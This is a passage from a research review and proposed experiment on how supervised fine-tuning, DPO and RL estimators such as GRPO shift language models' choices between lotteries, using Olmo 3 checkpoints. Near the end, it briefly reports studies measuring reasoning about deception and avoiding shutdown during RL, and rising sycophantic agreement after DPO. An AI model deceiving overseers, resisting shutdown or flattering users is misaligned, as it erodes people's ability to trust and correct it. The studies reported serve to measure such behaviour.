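If a fitted preference changes when the experimenter only rewords the question, a similar change after training is weak evidence of a new preference. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rewording on seven models with 35 pairs of lotteries, asking each question 256 times. The researchers first fitted prospect theory to choices with numerical probabilities. They then estimated the probability each model attached to 14 expressions, such as "likely" and "doubtful", by finding which numerical chance of a prize the model treated as equally attractive to a chance described by the expression. Finally, they replaced the numerical probabilities in the lotteries with the closest matching expressions and fitted the theory again.

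For most models, the curvature of the value function stayed fairly stable, but loss aversion and probability weighting shifted more. Smaller models were less stable than larger ones. Even with numerical probabilities, two of the seven models did not meet the researchers' standards for a reliable fit, and estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.01 to 4.

Some of this instability may come from the choice model, which has no parameter for decisiveness, or how consistently the language model chooses the option it values more. Any change in decisiveness therefore shows up in the other parameters. Suppose a risk-neutral language model with a decisiveness of $\beta=0.1$ per dollar chooses between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100. It chooses the flip 73% of the time. A fit that fixes $\beta$ at 1 and ignores probability weighting can match this only with a value function of about $x^{0.81}$,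 which is risk-averse. If the language model's $\beta$ rose to 1, the fitted exponent would also rise to 1, and the language model would no longer appear risk-averse. Words such as "likely" could plausibly make a language model less consistent, which would appear in the fit as a change in preference.

The measure of fit has the same weakness as accuracy. Wang, Lin and colleagues use a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfectly predicting every individual choice. A model that splits its choices 70 to 30 on every menu would score only about 0.12, even if the theory predicted those shares exactly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.116, although the predicted shares were off by less than five percentage points on average.

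### Separating belief from decision

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) reply to the sceptic in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. A model might take a risk because it underestimates the danger or because it is willing to accept it, so they asked each model to rate the danger from 0 to 100 and compared the rating with the model's behaviour. Six models from different developers and 100 people steered a drone through hidden winds, assigned urgency levels to patients, and divided money among investments with different volatility.

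The researchers sorted decisions into five categories from cautious to aggressive and fitted a curve relating them to the stated danger. The height of the curve measures how bold a model is at a given level of danger, and the slope measures how strongly it responds as the danger rises. The slopes varied from task to task, but five of the six models ranked in the same order by height in all three tasks. This is consistent with risk attitude being a stable trait and responsiveness depending on the task.

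The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, is 1.00 without Grok 4 (p = 0.017). With all six models, it is about 0.62, with a p-value of about 0.10 by the same approximation. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results overstates the agreement.

Even so, the remaining agreement is unlikely to be luck. If the rankings were random, the chance that some group of five models would have the same order in all three tasks would be less than 1 in 2,000. The small sample is a bigger problem for the claim that *most* language models have consistent risk attitudes. Even if these six models were a random sample, finding five consistent ones would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The models were not randomly sampled, and a model's rank depends on which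 others are in the comparison.

The agreement might also reflect how models use the rating scale. Suppose two models behave identically, but one rates a moderate danger at 80 and the other at 50. The first will look bolder when the two are compared at the same rating. If it gives high ratings in every task, it will look bolder in all of them without being more willing to take risks. In the drone task, models rated the danger only after finishing, so their actions could have influenced the rating. Attitudes and beliefs are also hard to separate statistically when a task does not state the probabilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* points out that its choice model can describe an agent that dislikes unknown odds as one with pessimistic beliefs.

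Sun and colleagues did not compare models before and after training. Their results make it more plausible that some models have a risk attitude that training could change, but a model could keep its rank across tasks whether or not reinforcement learning had changed that attitude.

### Tests that tell the accounts apart

The competing explanations predict different results on four kinds of test. The second row assumes a model that starts out risk-neutral.

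| Test | Greater decisiveness | Better calculation | A changed risk preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated options | Fewer mistakes | Fewer mistakes if the comparison needs arithmetic | Little change |
| Lotteries balanced in expected value | Choices become more consistent, but the total share of gambles stays the same | Similar | Gambles become more or less common overall |
| Questions that ask only for expected values | No change | More correct answers | No change |
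| Certainty equivalents from several methods | No change | Move towards expected value, if at all | Move in the same direction |

Dominated options are most informative when they are only slightly worse than the alternative. A model might mistakenly choose a 50% chance of $99 over a 50% chance of $100, but no risk preference would justify that choice. The error rate therefore measures decisiveness almost independently of risk preference, although comparing two prizes is easier than comparing two different lotteries.

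An experimenter can balance the lotteries by pairing each menu in which the safe option has the higher expected value with one in which the gamble's is higher by the same amount. The experimenter should keep the results for the two halves separate, because greater decisiveness shifts the rate of gambling in opposite directions in the two halves, while a new preference for safety lowers it in both.

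An experimenter can check whether the model could do the arithmetic before fine-tuning by asking the earlier checkpoint for expected values. If it could, yet refused favourable gambles that the model now accepts, better calculation is a poor explanation for the shift. If it could not, the experimenter can print the expected values in the menu for both checkpoints. If the shift then disappears, it probably came from better calculation, although printing the values may also encourage a model to use them. A drop in invalid answers would instead suggest that the model got better at following the answer format.

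Agreement between instruments is harder for the sceptic to explain. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* used DPO to train six models towards chosen utility functions, then gave them the Grable-Lytton questionnaire again. Training towards a risk-seeking function raised all six scores, by 2.6 to 5.4 points, and training towards a risk-averse one lowered all six, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Greater decisiveness, better arithmetic and better format-following are unlikely to move scores in opposite directions depending on the target. The sceptic's account is therefore weak for training that targets risk preferences, but it remains a serious alternative for ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no such target.

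## What checkpoints from successive training stages show

If group-relative rewards change risk preferences, a model's lottery choices should shift during reinforcement learning. If training examples matter more, the shift could come earlier, during supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can look for when the choices change. Ge and colleagues ran the only known comparison that tests separate checkpoints from all three stages on lotteries.

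### Twenty models and three pairs of lotteries

One study tested seven frontier models, seven open models and six intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. All its questions came from three pairs of options.

| Pair | First option | Second option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
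| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | Sure $3,500 | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains, making six questions with described odds. Another 48 questions showed the model a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of the odds. Ge and colleagues asked every question in both orders and with three kinds of request: for a letter only, for a one-sentence explanation or for a short mathematical one. With ten repetitions, each model gave 3,240 answers, only 360 of them to questions with described odds. In addition, 360 people in the United States chose between the same options.

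The models fell into two clusters. The choices of the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximizes expected value. These models hardly reacted to the order of the options, and their preferences reversed almost exactly between gains and losses. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, had correlations below 0.5 with the same agent and were sensitive both to the order of the options and to the switch between gains and losses.

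Neither cluster chose much like people. Among the frontier models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, but its answers had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human answers. People's choices were almost unrelated to expected value (correlation 0.14), probably because Ge and colleagues picked lotteries on which people tend to depart from it. Histories moved every frontier model's choices away from expected value, and moved those of the conversational models much further.

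The gain and loss versions in this study have different outcomes. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested whether wording matters when the outcomes stay the same. The models chose between saving a third of what was at risk for certain, such as 200 of 600 people, and a gamble that would save all or nothing. Describing the outcomes as losses rather than gains cut the share of safe choices by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62 for GPT-4.1 and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. All six models answered without a reasoning step, so the result supports the description of conversational models but does not test the reasoning cluster.

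### What differs within a pair of models

Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family to find out what separates the clusters. The table gives the parameters they fitted to choices with described odds. An exponent of 1 means a linear value function, and $\gamma=1$ means no distortion of probabilities. They limited every parameter to between 0.01 and 1,000.

| Model | Exponent | $\gamma$ | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
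|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two models in each Qwen pair have similar exponents but differ greatly in decisiveness. This fits the sceptical view that reasoning training makes models more consistent without changing their risk preferences.

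The Olmo pair appears to be an exception in its fitted parameters, which imply a certainty equivalent for a coin flip for $100 of about $44 for the Instruct model (risk-averse) and about $59 for the Think model (risk-seeking). But both sets of parameters favour the same option in all six described questions, so they differ in the fit only by how consistently each model chooses. GPT-5.1 has the same problem, with a fitted exponent of 0.87 that falls outside its own 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

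Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the clusters. Comparing the pairs does not isolate which part of that training matters, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extra pretraining on mathematics as well as its own supervised data and reinforcement learning. GRPO alone does not explain the gap, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also trained with it and is in the conversational cluster.

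### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data and checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3's training, which allows a closer look. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, go from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning (RL). The Instruct model answers directly. Its SFT starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and is followed by its own DPO and RL.

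The next table gives the fitted parameters at each stage, with the exponent before $\gamma$ and decisiveness for gains before decisiveness for losses.

| Checkpoint | Described: exponent, $\gamma$ | Described: decisiveness | Histories: exponent, $\gamma$ | Histories: decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, SFT | 0.88, 0.80 | 309, 130 | 2.40, 1.26 | 1.4, 0.01 |
| 7B Instruct, DPO | 0.88, 0.81 | 320, 142 | 1.50, 1.05 | 2.9, 0.07 |
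| 7B Instruct, RL | 0.88, 0.81 | 215, 121 | 1.25, 0.99 | 4.8, 1.3 |
| 7B Think, SFT | 1.27, 1.13 | 1,000, 509 | 0.78, 1.04 | 22, 11 |
| 7B Think, DPO | 1.33, 1.16 | 1,000, 1,000 | 0.98, 0.86 | 1,000, 824 |
| 7B Think, RL | 1.33, 1.16 | 1,000, 1,000 | 0.73, 0.71 | 1,000, 466 |
| 32B Think, SFT | 1.33, 1.16 | 1,000, 1,000 | 0.88, 0.95 | 418, 355 |
| 32B Think, DPO | 1.33, 1.16 | 1,000, 1,000 | 0.96, 0.89 | 1,000, 563 |
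| 32B Think, RL | 1.33, 1.16 | 1,000, 1,000 | 0.95, 1.07 | 1,000, 235 |

Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of DPO or RL and suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the main reason the two kinds of model diverge. One comparison supports them well, because it shows that supervised training can change a model's choices between described lotteries. The Instruct SFT checkpoint was made by giving the Think SFT checkpoint more supervised training, with no DPO or RL in between, and its choices are much less decisive.

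The change could still come from the answer format, since the second checkpoint no longer reasons before it answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) controlled for this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by also running the Think models with an empty reasoning block, which made them answer at once. The models' accuracy fell on hard tasks, but the variety of their answers did not recover, which pointed to the trained parameters rather than the format as the cause. Nobody has reported the same control for lotteries.

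### Why "no effect of RL" is a weak conclusion

After supervised fine-tuning, the Think models already chose nearly as an expected-value maximizer would on described lotteries, so later training stages could not bring them visibly closer to that behavior.

The test could also miss a real change in risk preference. An agent that always chooses the option it values more and doesn't distort probabilities gives the same six answers with any utility exponent from 0.74 to 1.23. Its certainty equivalent for a coin flip for $100 could therefore rise from $39 to $57 without changing any of its answers.

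Asking the same six questions more often would not help much. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) had a similar problem with five questions about loss aversion. All seven models it tested leaned the same way on average, but results varied so much between questions that the interval ran from −0.91 to 0.03. A sensitive enough test can, however, detect changes during RL. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used about 7,680 trials per Olmo 3 stage to measure how strongly models preferred coherent descriptions of a study's method to incoherent ones. The score rose from 0.39 after DPO to 0.61 after the second round of RL, with intervals of about ±0.03.

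Parameters at the limit of 1,000 are also hard to interpret. If a model always gives the same answer, any sufficiently large decisiveness fits equally well. Some of the reported 95% intervals have no width, such as 1,000 to 1,000, which reflects this insensitivity rather than precision. For the 7B Think model, the ratio of loss decisiveness to gain decisiveness, the study's proxy for loss aversion, rises from 0.51 to 1 at DPO. But both decisiveness values are so large that the apparent doubling may mean nothing.

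The 7B Think model did change on the histories, which are a harder test. Its decisiveness for gains rose from 22 after supervised fine-tuning (interval about 17 to 31) to the limit of 1,000 after DPO. The correlation between its choices and the fitted model's predictions rose from 0.61 to 0.96 over the same step, and to 1.00 after RL. The change was mainly a gain in consistency, and most of it happened at DPO.

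RL may have changed the same model's risk preference too. Taken at face value, its parameters for histories imply a certainty equivalent for the $100 coin flip of about $41 after SFT, $49 after DPO and $35 after RL. They also imply that the model would choose an 80% chance of $5,000 over a sure $3,500 after DPO, but the sure amount after RL. However, the interval for the exponent after RL runs from 0.47 to 1.11, which includes risk neutrality, and the 32B model's exponent hardly changed at that stage. Choice rates at each stage for the $5,000 menu alone would be better evidence than the fitted parameters.

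Ge and colleagues also capped answers at 1,024 tokens and calculated choice rates from valid answers only. If reasoning grows longer during training, a later checkpoint may hit the cap more often, and the questions it still answers may not be typical. They did not test the Olmo 3 base model either, so they could not measure what the first supervised stage changed.

### A fuller comparison, with brands instead of lotteries

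*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows how to make a stage-by-stage comparison more sensitive. Most language models answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but tend to choose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. To find where such differences originate, Parikh examined four checkpoints (base, SFT, DPO and RL) for each of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B.

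Parikh gave every checkpoint the same three-brand lists, in both orders, started the reply with "I'd pick", and read the probability of each brand. This gives a graded measure even when a model would nearly always pick the same brand, and it works for base models, which have no chat format. The main comparison covered 26 product categories, and Parikh computed the intervals by resampling the categories rather than repeated answers to the same question.

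Supervised fine-tuning kept the split between the usual brand and the recommended one close to the base model's. DPO then raised the recommended brand's share by 24 percentage points in Olmo 3 7B (90% interval 16 to 33), 11 in Tülu 3 and 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B. RL left the shares roughly unchanged.

Parikh also searched 260,000 preference pairs from Olmo 3's training data and found that the preferred answer recommended one of these brands three times and the rejected answer once. Training can evidently shift a preference with almost no direct examples of it, so a training set without lotteries could still change risk preferences.

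The apparent timing depended on the measure, however. When Parikh sampled Olmo 3 7B's picks from lists that the SFT checkpoint had written, the recommended brand's share was 34% after SFT, 36% after DPO and 42% after RL. Token probabilities for the same lists gave 37%, 51% and 50%. The increase came mainly at RL in the sampled picks, but at DPO in the token probabilities. A study of lotteries that used only one of these measures could easily attribute a change to the wrong stage.

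### What a released sequence can establish

Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages can show when a change occurred. If two models already differ before RL, their RL stages did not create that difference. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) found that small models often become more likely to repeat an illegal move after their prompt shows that the move failed. The Olmo 2 1B base model already had this tendency, and most of it disappeared during the DPO stage.

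Checkpoints show when a change happened only to within the gap between them. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested Olmo 3 7B Think at 13 points during RL on 76 prompts that invite reasoning about deception, avoiding shutdown and similar strategies. The share of answers with such reasoning was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO, 46% at step 200 of RL and 12% at the end. Comparing only the first and last RL checkpoints would have shown the fall but missed the earlier rise. The two AI judges agreed on only 55% of answers near the peak, so its height is uncertain.

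Training stages can also change behaviour in opposite directions, leaving the final model close to the base model. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), supervised fine-tuning taught models to hold out for good terms, while RL taught them to close deals. Both stages changed the models' behaviour, but the final models were within two percentage points of the base models on most measures.

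Attributing a change to the algorithm is much harder, because the algorithm, data and training signal all change at each new stage. *Olmo 3*'s RL stage also omits the division by the group's standard deviation, so testing that stage cannot show whether the division changes lottery choices. The released models come from one training run per stage, which leaves random variation between runs unmeasured.

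A training stage's effect also depends on the model it starts from. Karouzos and colleagues found that the same RL method slightly increased the variety of the Think model's answers and slightly reduced the Instruct model's. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied DPO and GRPO in both orders to models trained on survey opinions. The models exaggerated the majority opinion in their training data less when GRPO came last.

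Retraining a single stage can separate some of these causes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of wrongly agreeing with users more than doubled during the DPO stage. Repeating that stage with different parts of its data produced different rates, which suggests that the data contributed to the increase as well as the method.

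The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models may be the most useful released checkpoints for studying RL's effect on risk preferences, because their developers applied RL directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning or DPO first. They trained separate versions on mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. No known study has tested these models' choices between lotteries. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked one code version over 2,400 training steps and found that its accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%. It should be feasible to track lottery choices in the same way.

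If the versions' certainty equivalents diverged, the tasks and rewards would be the likely reason, since all the versions start from the same base model and use the same kind of RL. A shift in the same direction in every version would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the algorithm or from something all the tasks teach, such as reading a question carefully and answering in the required format.

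## An experiment that separates the algorithm from the reward, data and tasks

In released checkpoints, the algorithm, data and training signal change together from one training stage to the next. Separating their effects requires starting many training runs from one checkpoint and varying one ingredient at a time. The experiment proposed here combines published parts and most closely follows Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiment. It keeps their four estimators, which are methods of turning rewards into advantages (PPO, RLOO, GRPO and mean-only GRPO). It adds other rewards and tasks, and measures risk preferences instead of forecasts.

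### The starting checkpoint

The starting model should gamble on some trials and refuse on others. The Olmo 3 Think models would be a poor choice because, after supervised fine-tuning, they already chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximizer would. A model that never gambles would also be unsuitable, because training cannot reward a choice the model never makes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it before training and did not learn to. If a model gambles on a menu between 20% and 80% of the time, at least 83% of groups of eight responses will contain both choices.

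A model's answers before training do not reveal how it will respond to training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best of four runs reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. The experimenter should therefore run a short pilot and repeat the most important comparisons from a second checkpoint. The supervised checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct is a reasonable candidate, since its training data are public and its choices between lotteries were less decisive than those of the Think models.

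### Choosing the arms

An arm is several training runs with the same estimator, reward and tasks. Four estimators, five rewards (correctness, a preference reward model, money won, a curved function of money won, and a random reward) and four kinds of task (mathematics, general chat, gambles and a mixture) give 80 possible arms. Some make no sense, because a mathematics problem pays no money and most chat replies have no answer to check. The table lists 20 of the 80 and eight others, six for altered lotteries and two for RS-GRPO, the method with an adjustable risk parameter $\eta$.

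| Tasks | Reward | Estimators | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Money won | RLOO, mean-only GRPO, GRPO, PPO | 4 |
| Gambles, in three altered versions | Money won | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 6 |
| Gambles | Square root of money won | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 2 |
| Gambles | 1 for the higher expected value, otherwise 0 | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 2 |
| Gambles | Random | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 2 |
| Mathematics | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 2 |
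| Mathematics | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 | RS-GRPO with $\eta=2$ and $\eta=-2$ | 2 |
| Mathematics | Random | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 2 |
| General chat | Preference reward model | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 2 |
| General chat | Random | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 2 |
| Mixture of all three | Each task's own reward | Mean-only GRPO, GRPO | 2 |

Mean-only GRPO and GRPO appear together in twelve settings, so the experimenter can see whether the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation depends on the reward and tasks. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows why one setting is not enough. It tested five changes to a small language model's design. One of them, an attention gate that took its parameters from other layers, reduced the model's loss by 0.019 on its own but gave no benefit on average when combined with the others.

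Sengupta also saved effort by running a balanced half of the 32 possible combinations, twice each. This causes aliasing, which means that some effects cannot be separated from each other in the results. For example, the measured effect of the gate included any joint effect of the other four changes. The design here keeps complete pairs because the main question is the joint effect of estimator and reward.

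Several arms check the experiment itself. RLOO and mean-only GRPO differ only by a constant factor (8/7 in groups of eight), so any large gap between them points to a programming error or random variation between runs. The square-root reward is a positive control, which should make a model trained with mean-only GRPO more cautious. If it does not, either the training or the measurement has failed, and a lack of effect in the other arms means little.

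Experimenters should test the preference reward model before training with it, because it may already favour cautious or bold answers. Tülu 3's preference data came from ratings by GPT-4o, and Parikh found that DPO moved the model's choice 8 percentage points towards the brand GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). To test the reward model, experimenters can have it score pairs of replies that differ only in whether they advise taking a risk. With a larger budget, they could also train with a second reward model that leans the opposite way, to see whether the reward model or the estimator matters more.

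Two rewards can have the same expected payoff at the start of training yet lead to opposite results. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found this when it trained models with GRPO to say whether programs contain bugs, using either a reward from a checker or a reward from a lottery. The experimenter should therefore record the average and spread of rewards throughout training, not just at the start.

The mathematics problems should be new. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that some reported gains from reinforcement learning are unreliable because test problems leaked into the model's earlier training data.

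If the budget allows one more arm, it could use the raw reward as the advantage, with no baseline. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) examines each design choice starting from a setup this simple, with one training example and one rollout per round.

### Matching the size of the updates

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, $\sigma$, changes how far a model moves as well as which choices training favours. Bay and Yearick show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the length of one group's update is proportional to $\sigma$ under GRPO and $\sigma^2$ under mean-only GRPO. GRPO's update is therefore twice as large as mean-only GRPO's when half of the answers are right, and about three times as large when one in eight is right. After the same number of steps, a GRPO model might differ from a mean-only model only because it has moved further.

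The experimenter can remove the average difference by multiplying every mean-only advantage by one constant, estimated in a pilot:

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of }A_{\text{GRPO}}^2}{\text{mean of }A_{\text{mean-only}}^2}}$$

The earlier long shot offers a choice between a sure \$0.90 and a 10% chance of \$10. For groups of eight with four gambles, each drawn separately, the constant is about 0.5. Even with the correction, mean-only GRPO gives a group with one winning gamble advantages about seven times as large as those in a group with no winner, while GRPO gives both groups advantages of the same overall size. The experiment tests this difference, so the constant must be the same for every group. RLOO and PPO need their own constants.

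Equal advantages do not guarantee equal movement, so the experimenter should also save checkpoints often and compare models at the same distance from the start. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ the trained one. $D$ is zero if they give the same probabilities and grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under the starting model. The prompts $x$ should come from the training tasks, because matching on distance over the test lotteries could hide the change the experiment is meant to detect.

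*RL's Razor* (2025) supports this kind of matching. It found that the KL divergence on a new task reliably predicted how much a model forgot of its other abilities, and that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed the same curve. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across the models, methods and datasets in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), so two models at the same distance may still have changed in different ways. Matching on distance can also remove part of a real effect if one estimator moves models further. The experimenter should report a comparison at equal steps, which measures the practical effect of switching estimators, and one at equal distance, which measures the effect of the direction of training.

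The other settings should be the same in every arm:

- Each prompt gets eight responses, because group size alters the effect of the division.
- Clipping uses one threshold, and the number of updates per batch is the same.
- No estimator divides a response's contribution by its length.
- The KL penalty is zero. A fixed penalty would be relatively stronger in arms with smaller advantages.
- Runs with the same seed see the same prompts in the same order. Sengupta confirmed that the first batches matched by comparing digital fingerprints of them.

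PPO does not need groups of responses, but it should still get eight responses per prompt. Its value model needs some training on the starting model's responses before the main run, because poor early predictions would make PPO's updates noisier than the other algorithms'.

The comparison between RS-GRPO and mean-only GRPO needs similar care. The training in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong and used a looser upper clipping limit. This experiment should do neither.

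### What training on random rewards does

A random reward contains no information about which response is better, so it shows what the rest of the training procedure does by itself. The average update is zero, but the average behaviour can still change. Mao and colleagues give the approximate change in any smooth measure of behaviour $f$ after one step of size $\eta_{\text{step}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta f]\approx\frac{\eta_{\text{step}}^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla^2 f\;C\right)$$

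$C$ is the covariance of the random update, and $\nabla^2 f$ describes how sharply the measure curves as the parameters change. Suppose a model gambles with probability 10%, and a random update moves the logit of that probability up or down by 1 with equal chance. Its gambling rate becomes 23.2% or 3.9%, which average 13.6%, so across many runs noise alone would make this cautious model look more willing to gamble.

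The effects are often much larger in experiments. Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint eight times using GRPO, with rewards assigned by coin toss. The checkpoint solved 13.5% of arithmetic problems before this training. After 500 updates, the runs scored between 2.5% and 77.5%, with a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points. Four runs finished above 50%, but all four scored zero under a stricter rule that required the answer on a line in the requested format. Some of the variation therefore came from how the models wrote their answers.

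Researchers disagree about the cause. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping under random rewards provides no useful learning signal but lowers entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible responses. Lower entropy makes answers more predictable, which could look like greater decisiveness when a model chooses between lotteries. But clipping cannot explain every improvement, because Mao and colleagues also saw large gains in an earlier set of 55 runs in which they recorded no token outside the clipping range.

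Clay and colleagues trained Olmo 3 models with random rewards between 0 and 1 and found that the choice of prompts could reverse the effect on entropy. With 10,000 varied prompts, entropy rose, and the supervised checkpoint's scores collapsed on all three benchmarks at around step 400. With 100 mathematics prompts, the same checkpoint's entropy fell slightly. Its score on school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, but its general knowledge and instruction following were largely unaffected. Random-reward training on mathematics can't serve as the control for chat or gambles, so the design has a separate pair of random arms for each.

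None of these studies tested choices between lotteries. They also used random numbers as rewards, which would not suit the gambles here because their spread would differ from that of the real payoffs. A better control shuffles the real rewards among the eight responses in each group. Every group then keeps its mean and standard deviation, but a response that chose a sure \$0.90 is as likely to receive the jackpot as the response whose gamble won it.

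The control must differ from the run it is compared with only in its reward. In the main runs by Mao and colleagues, the random-reward arms also had a small additional loss term that the correct-reward arms lacked.

### Altered lotteries and what each view predicts

The six arms with altered lotteries start from the same menus. One version adds \$100 to every payoff, one turns every gain into an equal loss, and one multiplies the payoffs by 100. The prompt and the reward must change together, because otherwise the model would be rewarded for a different gamble from the one in its prompt.

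For the long shot, the versions are:

- **Original:** \$0.90 for certain, or a 10% chance of \$10.
- **Shifted:** \$100.90 for certain, or a 10% chance of \$110 and otherwise \$100.
- **Mirrored:** a certain loss of \$0.90, or a 10% chance of losing \$10.
- **Rescaled:** \$90 for certain, or a 10% chance of \$1,000.

The next table shows how training should change the rate of gambling on each version, with eight responses per prompt and a separate draw for each gamble.

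| View | Original | Shifted | Mirrored | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline has no effect (RLOO, mean-only GRPO, PPO) | More | More | Fewer | More |
| Dividing by the spread matters (GRPO) | Fewer | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| The objective contains loss aversion | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| The reward decides: money, any estimator | More | More | Fewer | More |
| The reward decides: square root of money, mean-only GRPO | Fewer | Slightly more | More | Fewer |
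| Only decisiveness grows | More of the option already favoured | Same | Same | Same |

The third row assumes a rule that doubles every negative advantage. Without some assumption of this kind, the idea that training objectives contain a risk attitude predicts nothing about money. The version based on clipping does not predict which way choices should move, but it implies that all four estimators should move them the same way, since all of them clip.

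The mirrored lotteries distinguish GRPO's division from loss aversion, and the shifted ones distinguish it from a square-root reward. Adding \$100 makes the square-root curve almost straight over the range of payoffs, so the long shot becomes slightly better than the sure amount under that reward. Adding \$100 has no effect on GRPO's division. For losses, the square-root reward in the table is minus the square root of the amount lost.

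In the rescaled version, the experimenter multiplies the stakes by 100 in only a random half of the menus. Mean-only GRPO should then learn the large-stakes menus much faster than the small-stakes ones, while GRPO should learn both at a similar pace. If the stakes in every menu were multiplied by the same factor, the matching constant would remove this difference.

The training set also needs menus in which the sure amount is slightly better, such as \$1.10 against the same long shot. Otherwise a model could earn the most by always gambling, without reading the numbers. It should include coin flips too, such as one for \$100 against a sure \$45. Both estimators favour that flip in groups of eight, so a large difference between them on this choice would need another explanation.

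### Testing whether a shift transfers

A model that learns to refuse long shots during training may have learned only how to answer one kind of question. The experimenter therefore tests every model, including those trained on mathematics or chat, on lotteries with new numbers and wording, on certainty equivalents from price lists, and on mixed gambles, which can win or lose money. Jiao and colleagues found that changes in social preferences can carry over to new tasks, since training a model on one game made it more selfish in others.

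The price lists should cover gambles with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a prize. A model that has become generally risk-averse will have lower certainty equivalents for all three. GRPO's division should lower the certainty equivalent for the 10% gamble, raise it for the 90% gamble and change it little for the 50% gamble. Averaging the three could hide this pattern, because the fall and the rise would partly cancel.

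The main result should be each certainty equivalent as a percentage of the gamble's expected value, reported alongside decisiveness. The experimenter should also count invalid answers under both a strict and a lenient scoring rule, because random-reward training changed answer formats so much in the arithmetic experiments.

### How to analyse the results

The unit of replication is a training run. Asking one trained model 10,000 questions measures that model precisely, but doesn't show how a second run with another seed would turn out. Several checkpoints from one run don't show this either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the same run, and its statistical models allow for the correlation between them.

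The effect of dividing by the standard deviation is the gap between the GRPO and mean-only GRPO arms in the same setting. Subtracting the corresponding gap under shuffled rewards gives a difference in differences:

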